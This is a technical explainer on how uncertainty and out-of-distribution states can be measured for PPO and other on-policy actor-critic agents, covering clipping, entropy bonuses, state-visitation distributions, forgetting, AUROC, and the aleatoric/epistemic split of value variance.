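# Uncertainty and out-of-distribution states in PPO and other on-policy actor-critic agents

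## PPO, and how supervised learning measures uncertainty

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a game player. The agent acts in an environment that gives numerical rewards, and PPO then raises the probability of the actions that did better than expected. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO as a simpler substitute for trust region policy optimization, an earlier method that strictly limited how much one update could change the agent's behaviour. Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization*, call PPO the de facto standard of its class, with uses ranging from robot locomotion to fine-tuning large language models.

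A PPO agent outputs an action in every state, including states very different from those in its training, and the standard algorithm has no way to flag them. If a number computed alongside the action rose in unfamiliar states, the agent could use it to decide when to ask for human help or switch to a hard-coded backup policy. Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) had this use in mind in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*. Supervised learning, which fits a model to examples with known answers, already has several such measures. Whether they work in PPO depends on how PPO collects and uses its data.

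### States, returns and values

At each time step $t$, the agent observes a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. A transition consists of $s_t$, $a_t$ and $s_{t+1}$. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ assigns a probability to every action in every state. If there are only a few discrete actions, the policy gives a short list of probabilities for each state. For continuous actions, such as joint torques, it is usually a Gaussian whose mean depends on the state.

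The return from step $t$ is the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually just below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return if the agent starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The value depends on the policy as well as the state, so a position halfway along a tightrope has a high value under a policy that can balance and a low value under one that cannot. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ measures how much better $a$ is than the policy's average behaviour in $s$.

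PPO trains two networks, which share layers in some implementations. The actor, or policy network, gives the probability distribution over actions in each state, and the critic predicts the expected future reward from a state under the current policy. When PPO fine-tunes a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the critic in this setting as an additional copy of the model that predicts the return at each token.

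A policy also determines which states the agent visits. The state-visitation distribution describes how often each state occurs when a given policy acts in a given environment, and it changes whenever the policy changes.

### One PPO iteration

PPO begins each iteration by running several copies of the actor in parallel for $T$ steps each. It stores the states, actions and rewards, along with the probability the actor gave to each action it took. For Atari games, Schulman and colleagues used 8 copies and 128 steps, giving a batch of 1,024 transitions.

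The algorithm then has to judge each action in the batch. It cannot observe the true advantage, so it estimates one from the critic's errors. The building block is the temporal-difference residual,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which compares the critic's prediction at $s_t$ with one real reward plus the critic's prediction a step later. A positive residual means that the step went better than predicted. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, adds up the residuals from $t$ to the end of the segment with shrinking weights:

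$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + \dots + (\gamma\lambda)^{T-1-t}\,\delta_{T-1}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate uses only the first residual, so its variance is low, but any error in the critic biases it. At $\lambda = 1$ the sum equals the observed return minus $V(s_t)$, which has high variance but, over a complete episode, no bias from the critic's errors. Common settings are $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, so each further residual weighs 0.9405 times the one before. Residuals of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4 then give an advantage of about 0.46, and residuals much more than 17 steps ahead have little effect. A PPO segment often ends before the episode does, in which case $V(s_T)$ is used as the estimate of all later rewards. The critic's errors therefore affect the advantages used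 to train the actor.

With the advantages in hand, PPO updates the actor. Let

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

be the probability of the stored action under the actor's present parameters $\theta$, divided by its probability when the agent took it. PPO maximizes the clipped objective

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],$$

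where $\hat{\mathbb E}_t$ is the average over the batch and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Suppose the old actor took an action with probability 0.5 and the advantage came out positive. Raising the probability to 0.6 improves the objective. Raising it further earns nothing, because the ratio has reached 1.2 and the clip holds it there. For a negative advantage the gain stops at 0.4. The minimum matters in the remaining case: if earlier updates have pushed a good action's probability down, the unclipped term is the smaller one, and the gradient still pulls the probability back up.

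Clipping removes the incentive for large policy changes but does not forbid them, and it still improves scores substantially. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. The second average is negative because, on one task, the unrestrained version ended up far worse than the random policy it started from.

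The critic learns by ordinary regression. Its loss is the squared error

$$L^{\text{VF}}(\psi) = \big(V_\psi(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\big)^2,$$

with $\psi$ the critic's parameters. The target is an estimate of the return, either the discounted sum of observed rewards or, in many implementations, the old critic's prediction plus the GAE advantage, $V_{\text{old}}(s_t) + \hat A_t$. The order of operations is deliberate: the advantages come from the critic as it stood before this fit. If the critic first overfitted the batch, the GAE paper by Schulman and colleagues points out, the residuals would shrink to zero and leave the actor nothing to learn from.

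PPO splits each batch into minibatches and makes several passes, or epochs, over it, then discards it and collects new data with the updated actor. On Atari, PPO ran 3 epochs with minibatches of 256, which gave 12 updates per batch. On simulated robots, it ran 10 epochs over a 2,048-step segment with minibatches of 64, which gave 320 updates.

### The entropy bonus

Many implementations add a third term to the objective. Policy entropy is the randomness of one action distribution,

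$$H(\pi(\cdot\mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log \pi(a\mid s),$$

and it is highest when all actions are equally likely. With four actions at 25% each it is 1.39; with one action at 97% and the rest at 1% it is 0.17. The full objective becomes $L^{\text{CLIP}} - c_1 L^{\text{VF}} + c_2 H$, so the optimizer gains a little by keeping the actor random. The purpose is exploration. An actor that settles early on one action stops collecting evidence about the others.

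The experimenter chooses the coefficient $c_2$. Schulman and colleagues set it to 0.01 on Atari and dropped the bonus on the simulated robot tasks. Evidence on whether the bonus helps is mixed. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, found that in some environments a more random policy smooths the optimization problem and allows larger learning rates. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) interprets the continuous-control results as showing that how much the bonus helps depends on the initial policy and the task's dynamics. The bonus's effect on entropy is also hard to predict. *Magistral* (2025) reports that, with the same coefficient, entropy during language-model training fell on a mathematics dataset despite the bonus but rose out of control on a mixture of mathematics and code.

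Gaussian policies have a quirk of their own. In common implementations the network sets the mean of each action from the state, while the standard deviation $\sigma$ is a free parameter that ignores the state. The entropy of such a Gaussian is

$$H = \sum_i \big(\log\sigma_i + \tfrac12\log 2\pi e\big),$$

which contains no mean and no state. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, draw out what this does to training: the usual bonus widens the spread with a constant push and exerts no direct pull on the mean. They trained a simulated walker with 80 muscles, whose actions pass through a squashing function that keeps them within limits. With the usual bonus, 71% of muscle commands ended up close to a limit. Without any bonus the share was 30%, and measuring the entropy after the squashing brought it to 19%. How random a trained actor looks thus depends partly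 on settings that have little to do with what it has learned about any particular state.

### Why "on-policy" is a matter of degree

An on-policy method trains only on data collected by the current policy or a very recent version of it, while an off-policy method keeps a large store of old transitions and reuses them. PPO is on-policy, although only the first of those 320 updates uses data from exactly the policy it is changing, so that every ratio $\rho_t$ equals 1. By the last update, the actor has changed 319 times and the batch is slightly stale. Montenegro and colleagues describe this as a mild distribution shift within each cycle and treat on-policy and off-policy methods as ends of a spectrum.

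The effective sample size measures how stale a batch is. It is the fraction of the batch that remains useful after reweighting by the ratios, and it equals $1/(1+\chi^2)$, where $\chi^2$ measures the distance between the new policy and the one that collected the data. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) uses it to judge how far a batch has drifted. If a policy moves from 50/50 to 60/40 between two actions, $\chi^2$ is 0.04 and the effective sample size is about 96% of the batch. So the drift within one iteration is usually small. But the ratios correct only the choice of actions. The states are still those the old policy visited, and the theory behind PPO accounts for that mismatch with a penalty that grows as the two policies move apart.

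PPO can tolerate older data than its rule of discarding each batch after training suggests. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, noticed that $\pi_{\text{old}}$ both corrects for the policy that gathered the data and serves as the reference point for the clip, which limits the size of the update. In experiments on 16 procedurally generated video games, they held data in a buffer for several iterations before training on it. When they used the same old policy for both purposes, even slightly stale data hurt performance. When they used a recent policy for the clip and kept the policy that gathered the data for the correction, performance barely suffered until the data was about eight iterations old, or more than 500,000 environment steps. Plain PPO uses the same policy for both and trains on one batch at a time.

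### Two kinds of uncertainty in supervised learning

A supervised classifier starts from a fixed training set of pairs: an input $x$ and its label $y$. The labels exist before training and stay put. An input from the same source as the training set is in-distribution, and one from elsewhere is out-of-distribution (OOD). The border can be fuzzy, but the set that defines it is sitting on a disk and anyone can inspect it. (For a PPO agent, what counts as in-distribution needs a definition of its own.)

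A network that reads handwritten digits may be given a sloppy stroke that could be a 1 or a 7. If people who write like that mean 1 half the time, more training examples will not settle which digit this writer intended, because the uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and relevant data would reduce it. It arises when the network is given a photograph of a shoe, or a digit in a script absent from the training set.

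Writers on PPO have not used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" consistently. Bykovets and colleagues tie OOD detection mostly to aleatoric uncertainty, though they say their measures do not separate the two kinds and can stand for the total. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) describe an earlier detector for value-based agents that uses epistemic uncertainty. Their reasoning is that training lowers this uncertainty for states the agent has met and leaves it higher elsewhere. The epistemic reading fits the definitions above better, because more data would reduce the uncertainty about an unfamiliar input.

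The cheapest measure needs only a single network. A classifier's last layer produces one raw score, or logit, $z_i$ per class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Softmax confidence is the largest of these probabilities, and one minus it serves as an uncertainty score. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.67, and doubling them raises it to 0.87. The formula has no term for distance from the training data, and the probabilities must sum to 1 for any input, so a shoe that happens to produce one large logit is classified as a digit with high confidence. Low confidence is also ambiguous, because both the sloppy 1 and the shoe can produce it.

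Comparing predictions from several sub-models helps with that ambiguity. The sub-models may be separately trained networks (an ensemble) or versions of one network with different units switched off (dropout and masks), and the disagreement between their outputs serves as the measure of uncertainty. They all fit the same training labels, so they should agree on inputs similar to the training set, but they may disagree on other inputs, where no labels constrain them.

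Suppose three sub-models estimate the probability that an image shows a 7:

| Input | Sub-model estimates | Average | Entropy of the average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sloppy digit | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar script | 0.99, 0.50, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

The two rows have the same averaged prediction, and therefore the same entropy, and differ only in how much the sub-models disagree. The entropy of the average can be split into the average of the sub-models' own entropies, usually read as aleatoric uncertainty, and a remainder due to disagreement, usually read as epistemic uncertainty. The remainder is zero for the sloppy digit and 0.42 of the total 0.69 for the unfamiliar script.

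How well disagreement measures uncertainty depends on how much the sub-models differ. Three near-copies of one network will agree even on the shoe, so the disagreement score will be low although the shoe is unfamiliar to all three.

### From a score to a detector

Each of these measures yields an OOD score, a number meant to be higher when an input is unfamiliar. A detector flags an input as OOD when its score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of OOD inputs that are flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that are flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUROC.

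That area, the AUROC, is the probability that a random OOD example scores higher than a random in-distribution one, with ties counting half. Suppose three OOD inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four familiar ones score 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The 0.9 and the 0.6 are each higher than all four familiar scores, and the 0.3 is higher than two. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. At a threshold of 0.55, this detector flags two of the three OOD inputs with no false alarms. At 0.25, it flags all three but also flags half of the familiar inputs.

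A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the detector is more confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, so it misleads anyone who relies on it. Reversing the sign of the scores in the example would change the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.17. Reversing the sign would likewise raise an AUROC of 0.17 to 0.83, but knowing in advance that a detector's scores need reversing requires labelled OOD examples.

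OOD states are normally unavailable when the threshold has to be set. Sedlmeier and colleagues treat OOD detection as a one-class problem because only familiar states are available at training time. In practice, one might set the threshold so that 5% of familiar states exceed it, without knowing how many OOD states it will catch. The AUROC also doesn't account for how rare OOD states are. If one state in a thousand is OOD, a detector that catches 90% of them at a 5% false positive rate raises 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones in every 100,000 steps.

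### Where PPO departs from the supervised case

PPO breaks three assumptions behind the way supervised learning measures uncertainty. The first is that the training data is fixed. A PPO agent generates its own training data and replaces it at every iteration, and each update to the actor changes the distribution of the next batch. Unlike a digit classifier, a finished agent has no stored dataset that represents its training distribution.

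There is also no single correct label for a state. The environment returns a reward for the action the agent tried but doesn't show which action was right, and the advantage estimate only compares the tried action with the actor's average. Bykovets and colleagues note that two actions may be equally good. In that case, an actor that splits its probability between them has made no mistake.

The critic resembles a supervised model more closely, since it does regression on numerical targets, but its targets change during training. They estimate the return under the current policy, so the same state can have very different targets in iterations 10 and 500. In implementations that use $V_{\text{old}}(s_t) + \hat A_t$, each target also includes the critic's earlier prediction.

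## What counts as a familiar state when the agent gathers its own data

A state is familiar only relative to some set of data. For a PPO agent, that set could be everything it has collected since training began, or only what its latest policy collects. The two can differ greatly, because changes to the policy change which states the agent visits.

### The state-visitation distribution

The state-visitation distribution makes this dependence exact. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of starting states. The discounted version, as *On the Global Optimum Convergence of Momentum-based Policy Gradient* (2021) defines it, is

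$$d^\pi_\rho(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h\,\Pr(s_h = s \mid s_0\sim\rho,\ \pi).$$

The probability of being in $s$ after $h$ steps is multiplied by $\gamma^h$, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the distribution sum to 1. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) uses an undiscounted version, which is the proportion of time the agent spends in each state over very many episodes. This version is closer to what PPO's networks train on, since PPO normally weights early and late steps in a batch equally.

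Small changes in the policy can change this distribution a lot. For example, if an agent can reach a room only by turning left at ten junctions in a row, and it turns left with probability 0.5 each time, it gets there in one episode out of 1,024. If one PPO iteration raises each probability to 0.6, where the clip removes any incentive to raise it further, the agent gets there in one episode out of 165. It visits the room about six times as often, although no single action has become more than 20% more likely. An update leaves the distribution unchanged only in special cases, such as when it changes the policy only in states the agent never reaches.

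*Stable Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Divergence Regularization* (2020) also defines the state-action visitation distribution, $d^\pi_\rho(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$. Unlike the state distribution, it can identify an unusual action in a very common state.

### Four definitions of "in-distribution"

At least four sets of states could count as in-distribution for a PPO agent. The *seen* set contains every state the agent encountered at any point in training. The *visited* set contains the states that the final policy visits. The *reachable* set contains every state that some policy could reach in the training environments. The *competent* set contains the states from which the policy performs well.

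*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) formally defines two of these. Its on-policy states, which correspond to the visited set, are those the agent encounters with probability greater than a small threshold $\alpha$ when it follows its own policy. A state is reachable if the agent would encounter it with probability above $\alpha$ under at least one policy. Weltevrede and colleagues set that threshold to zero, so any non-zero probability is enough.

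The competent set needs a standard of performance. Witty and colleagues supply one by comparing the value that the policy achieves with the best value that any policy could achieve from the same state. In the notation used so far, a state is in the competent set if

$$V^*(s) - V^\pi(s) < \beta,$$

where $V^*$ is the value under the best possible policy and $\beta$ is a small tolerance.

A robot's joint angles are real numbers, so the agent almost never meets exactly the same state twice. A state therefore has to count as "seen" or "visited" if the agent has been within some chosen distance of it.

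Weltevrede and colleagues use the term differently. They test agents in mazes that the agents did not train in, and call this in-distribution generalization because the same random generator produces the training and test mazes. The agent could not have reached any state in the test mazes during training, so another paper could call the same mazes OOD.

### The argument for the final policy's states

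Bykovets and colleagues treat visited states as familiar, based on a comparison of three ways of training. An offline agent trains repeatedly on a fixed store of good and bad trajectories, so it can give consistent estimates even in states that a good policy would avoid. Off-policy methods such as deep Q-networks (DQN) and soft actor-critic (SAC) store past transitions in a replay buffer, so they keep training on old states after the policy has moved elsewhere. PPO has no replay buffer, so Bykovets and colleagues count only a narrow band of states along the active policy's trajectories as familiar.

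Under this definition, two PPO agents trained on the same task can have different in-distribution sets. The definition is also convenient, because anyone with the trained agent can run it and record the states it visits. Bykovets and colleagues collected the in-distribution examples for their experiments this way.

They exclude states that the agent met early in training and no longer visits often, because a network can lose earlier abilities when it learns something new (catastrophic forgetting). They present this as an assumption about on-policy training, and how well it holds needs to be tested empirically.

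### How much PPO networks forget

A network can lose an ability without training on any data that contradicts it, because the network uses the same parameters for many states. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. An agent on a line has to walk right to fetch an apple (phase 1) and then left to bring it home (phase 2). Its observation $o$ is $-c$ in phase 1 and $c$ in phase 2. It goes right with probability $\sigma(wo+b)$, where $w$ and $b$ are its only parameters and $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability. The agent starts with parameters that solve phase 2, but it has to learn phase 1 before it can reach phase 2 again.

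The side effect of that learning follows from the gradients. Whenever a step on phase 1 data raises the phase 1 score by 1, it changes the phase 2 score by

$$\frac{1-c^2}{1+c^2}.$$

At $c=0.5$, each one-point increase in the phase 1 score raises the phase 2 score by 0.6, which is the wrong direction. If the agent starts with a phase 2 score of −2.5, it correctly goes left 92% of the time in phase 2. If learning phase 1 then raises the phase 1 score by 3, the phase 2 score becomes −0.7 and the agent goes left only 67% of the time. At $c=1$ the two phases no longer interfere. Wołczyk and colleagues ran this task with REINFORCE, a simpler on-policy method, and found more forgetting at smaller $c$. Forgetting also increased when the walk to the apple was longer, because the agent then reached phase 2 less often early in training.

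Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, study the same side effect in full-sized networks. They call it churn, meaning that an update changes a network's outputs on inputs outside the batch. They found clear churn in PPO's actor on simulated robots. Clipping gives no guarantee against it, because PPO computes its probability ratios only for the states in the current batch. Churn need not make the agent worse, but adding a penalty on it usually improved returns. With networks four times wider than usual, the penalty raised the average return for a simulated four-legged robot from about 3,014 to 4,917.

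In tests, PPO agents have lost skill at earlier tasks after training on new ones. In *DisCoRL* (2019), an agent lost its ability to do its first task as it neared convergence on a second, although stopping sooner would have left it reasonably good at both. *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeated such a switch many times. A PPO agent trained to cross a small grid world with obstacles until it succeeded 80% of the time, then trained in an empty grid until its success at the crossing fell to 10% or less. The agent forgot and relearned the crossing every time. The forgetting slowed over successive cycles in six training runs and kept a roughly regular pace in others.

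In those experiments, the experimenter removed the old task. The case that Bykovets and colleagues describe is closer to a change of route within a single task, and Wołczyk and colleagues came nearer to it with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. They pre-trained an agent on the part of the game from Room 7 onward, then had it play the whole game from the first room, using PPO with an exploration bonus. Its success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably while it was learning the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached Room 7 again, but never returned to the pre-trained level. In another run, the researchers stored states from the pre-training and penalized the agent for departing from its old actions in those states, and the agent kept its skill. The network evidently had enough capacity for both parts of the game, but plain PPO lacked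 data from the later part.

Forgetting can also occur within one unchanging game. *Trial without Error* (2017) trained A3C, an on-policy actor-critic method older than PPO, to play Pong while a safety system blocked any catastrophic action the agent tried. After the agent had mastered the game, its probability of trying such an action kept varying between $10^{-9}$ and 0.3. Making the agent always choose its most probable action did not reduce the attempts, but setting the learning rate to zero did, so continued training was the likely cause. An agent that avoids a mistake stops collecting data about it, and later updates can undo what it had learned.

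A replay buffer protects an earlier ability, but only while it holds enough of the relevant data. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to park a car perpendicularly for 500,000 steps, then switched them to diagonal parking. PPO, which has no replay buffer, lost the perpendicular manoeuvre after the switch. SAC, which has one, began to lose it only around step 1.25 million, as samples of the old task made up a shrinking share of its training data.

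*RL's Razor* (2025) found that language models forget less with on-policy reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning on given answers. It compared four training objectives, with and without on-policy data and with and without negative examples, and found that the on-policy data explained the difference. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reached the same conclusion across several tasks and model families. These results don't conflict with those of Bykovets and colleagues, who compare on-policy learning with methods that rehearse old states. *RL's Razor* also found that forgetting grows with the distance between the fine-tuned and original models' outputs on the new task, which on-policy fine-tuning tends to keep small. A PPO agent's outputs change much more when it starts from random weights and later abandons one route for another.

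This protection is also not general. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found catastrophic forgetting across reinforcement learning methods when models that process images and text learned a series of tasks. Training often includes a penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, but the penalty is applied to data from the current task, while forgetting depends on how far the model drifts on earlier tasks. Wołczyk and colleagues had found the same problem in the dungeon game *NetHack*. A penalty on currently visited states did not preserve the agent's skill at a box-pushing puzzle well, because the puzzle was deep in the dungeon and the agent did not get that far early in fine-tuning. A penalty on stored expert states kept training that skill.

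Later training may even improve the agent's performance in some states it no longer visits. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) separates forgetting from backward transfer, in which learning on new data improves performance on old tasks. The evidence makes forgetting a serious risk in states that a PPO agent no longer visits, but its speed and extent vary too much to assume that the agent forgets how to act in all of them. The argument of Bykovets and colleagues also has a gap, because it uses forgetting, which is a loss of competence, to justify a definition based on visits. If the agent still acts well in an old state, forgetting gives no reason to exclude it.

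### A worked example with two routes

Suppose an agent can reach its goal by route A or route B. It takes A in batches 1 to 40 and switches to B for batches 41 to 100, but the final policy still takes A in 1% of episodes. With 2,048 steps in a batch and 20 steps in an episode, each batch holds about 102 episodes, so the agent took A roughly 4,100 times before the switch. The final policy takes A about once per batch on average, and about 36% of its batches contain no episodes on route A.

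A state halfway along A belongs to both the seen set, since the agent passed through it thousands of times, and the reachable set. Whether it belongs to the visited set depends on the threshold. The agent meets it in 1% of episodes, so it is included at $\alpha = 0.1\%$ but excluded at $\alpha = 5\%$. Bykovets and colleagues don't specify a threshold, but their wording excludes states like this one, which the agent met early and no longer visits frequently.

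Under their practical recipe, which states count as familiar depends partly on luck. If someone runs the finished agent for 10 episodes to record its familiar states, the chance of seeing route A is about 10%. With 100 episodes, it is 63%. If the agent always takes its most probable action, in an environment with no randomness and a fixed start, it will never take route A, however long the recording lasts.

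Whether a state halfway along A belongs to the competent set has to be tested by starting the agent there many times and comparing its average return with the best achievable. The forgetting experiments are consistent with either result. Trips along A still supply about 1% of the training data, which may be enough to maintain the skill, but the other 99% can interfere with it. None of those experiments isolates the effect of such a small share.

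The table adds two further states to the comparison, both in the same maze-like environment.

| Definition | Halfway along route A | Side corridor that the agent never entered | Room that the training maze lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | In | Out | Out |
| Visited | Depends on the threshold | Out at any practical threshold | Out |
| Reachable | In | In | Out |
| Competent | Needs a test | Needs a test | Needs a test |

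### Rare states and impossible states

An actor with a softmax output gives every action a nonzero probability. As long as PPO's final policy samples its actions, it can reach any state that some policy can reach in a finite number of steps, so with a threshold of zero the visited set equals the reachable set. Suppose the side corridor requires ten actions in a row that each have a probability of 1%. The agent would enter it in one episode out of $10^{20}$, so a threshold of zero would count the corridor as visited even though it would be absent from any real batch.

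Other states are unreachable in training whatever the agent does. Weltevrede and colleagues used a grid world of four connected rooms in which the positions of the doorways and the goal vary. A test layout is reachable only if its doorways and goal both match those of one of the 200 training layouts. Witty and colleagues produced unreachable states in *Amidar*, a video game in which the player fills in line segments on a grid while avoiding five enemies. They rebuilt the game so that they could, for instance, fill in a segment before play began.

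More exploration can supply data on a rare state, but a state that the training environment cannot produce requires a change to that environment or an agent that generalizes. Changed dynamics are another problem, because a robot on a slippery floor can be in a familiar-looking pose in which its usual action no longer works.

### Unfamiliarity and incompetence

An agent may handle unfamiliar states well if it has learned to use the right features. Weltevrede and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny cross-shaped grid world that has four training versions, each with its own background colour. Along the best paths, the agent can choose the right move from the colour alone. A PPO agent learned all four versions perfectly but failed when the background had a new colour. Colour does not predict the right move across all the reachable states, and an agent trained on this wider set coped with the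 new colour.

Their method, Explore-Go, widens the set by starting each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps. PPO trains only on the steps that follow, so its data still comes from its current policy, but from more varied starting points. In the four-room grid world, PPO with Explore-Go performed better than plain PPO on 200 test layouts outside the seen, visited and reachable sets, even though it performed worse in training.

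It is just as common for an agent to handle a familiar state badly. The *NetHack* agent that Wołczyk and colleagues started with rarely left the first level, so it was most familiar with the states there. Fine-tuning with a penalty against forgetting raised its score from about 5,000 points to more than 10,000, so the original agent had much room to improve.

A competent agent can still earn a low return. A walking robot that has already lost its balance may fall under any policy, in which case $V^*$ and $V^\pi$ are both low and the gap between them is small. Since $V^*$ is rarely known, Witty and colleagues trained a separate benchmark agent on each altered version of *Amidar*. With one line segment added, the benchmark reached 94% of the reward that the standard agent earned in the normal game. With some enemies removed, it reached only 14%, so one could not tell from a standard agent's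 low score in that version how much better another agent might do.

An agent that asks for help whenever a state is unfamiliar will interrupt some tasks it could have finished and continue through familiar states that it handles badly. A designer who wants to prevent failures needs to know which states the agent handles competently. This set is the hardest to establish because it requires tests in states that may be dangerous or unavailable. Counting visits is easier, but visit counts predict failure only as well as familiarity tracks competence in the task.

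### How one unusual action leads to more unusual states

Unusual states tend to occur in runs. In the two-route example, a single action with 1% probability at the fork puts the agent on route A for the rest of the episode. If the fork comes at the first step, up to 19 uncommon states follow, even if every later action is the policy's most probable one.

Witty and colleagues used this effect to create test states. They let a trained agent play *Amidar* for between 100 and 900 steps, forced 10 or 20 random actions and then gave control back. Their agents were deep Q-networks, so the results are not direct evidence about PPO. The agents performed poorly in states only slightly off their usual path. In normal play their value errors were small and centred on zero, but they consistently overestimated the value of unusual states, so a drop in estimated value would not have revealed those states.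 Beginning each training episode with 50 random actions made the agents much more robust and nearly doubled their reward when they took over from a human player partway through a game.

PPO gets some of this practice during ordinary training, because it samples its actions and so reaches the states that its own small deviations lead to. A policy with little randomness left gets less practice. Sampling also rarely produces ten unlikely actions in a row, but a shove or a motor fault can immediately put a robot in the kind of state that such a sequence would lead to.

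Runs of unusual states also make a detector's test results, such as its AUROC, less certain than they would be with the same number of independent states. If an experimenter collects 1,900 states from 100 trips along route A, the test set contains at most 100 separate deviations, and the 19 states within each trip will tend to have similar OOD scores.

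## What uncertainty about a state's value means

A PPO critic estimates the average return from a state, and value uncertainty is uncertainty about that average. Returns can vary widely even when the average is known exactly, so a measure of value uncertainty has to distinguish uncertainty about the average from variation in the returns.

### Random returns and unknown averages

Suppose the return from some state is always either 0 or 20. In the first of three possible cases, the chance of getting 20 is known to be 50%. In the second, it is either 30% or 70%, with no evidence favouring either. In the third, the return is the same every time, but there is no evidence yet on whether it is 0 or 20. In all three cases, the next return is equally likely to be 0 or 20, so its variance is 100. The cases differ in how much of that variance more data would remove.

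The law of total variance makes the split. Let $m$ be a possible environment, meaning one set of transition probabilities and rewards that fits the data so far. For a fixed policy $\pi$ and a state $s$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \underbrace{\mathbb E_m\big[\mathrm{Var}(G\mid m)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_m\big(V^{\pi,m}(s)\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The aleatoric term is the spread of returns within each possible environment, averaged over those environments. The epistemic term is the spread of the state's value across those environments.

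| Knowledge about the state | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of 20 is 50% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The chance of 20 is either 30% or 70% | 84 | 16 | 100 |
| The return is always 0 or always 20 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) states this law for action values and gives it the same interpretation. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) checks a similar split at its two extremes. All of the variance is epistemic with no data and aleatoric with infinite data.

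Distributional reinforcement learning trains a critic to predict the whole distribution of returns instead of its mean. This captures aleatoric uncertainty but does not measure epistemic uncertainty. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how to measure epistemic uncertainty by sampling possible environments. Each sampled environment has its own distribution of returns, and the mean of that distribution is a single value. The values from many sampled environments form a distribution over values.

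The agent's own random choice of actions also counts as a source of aleatoric uncertainty (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023, *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*). If going left at a fork earns 10, going right earns 6 and the policy picks each half the time, the value of the fork is exactly 8 and the returns have a standard deviation of 2. More data from this policy won't reduce that spread, but PPO training will, because the policy gradually settles on going left. So for a PPO agent, aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only while the policy stays fixed.

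The critic's training loss mixes the two kinds. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) splits the expected squared error between a prediction and its target. In the notation for state values, the split is

$$\mathbb E\big[(V^{\text{targ}} - V_\psi(s))^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(V^{\text{targ}}) + \big(V_\psi(s) - \mathbb E[V^{\text{targ}}]\big)^2.$$

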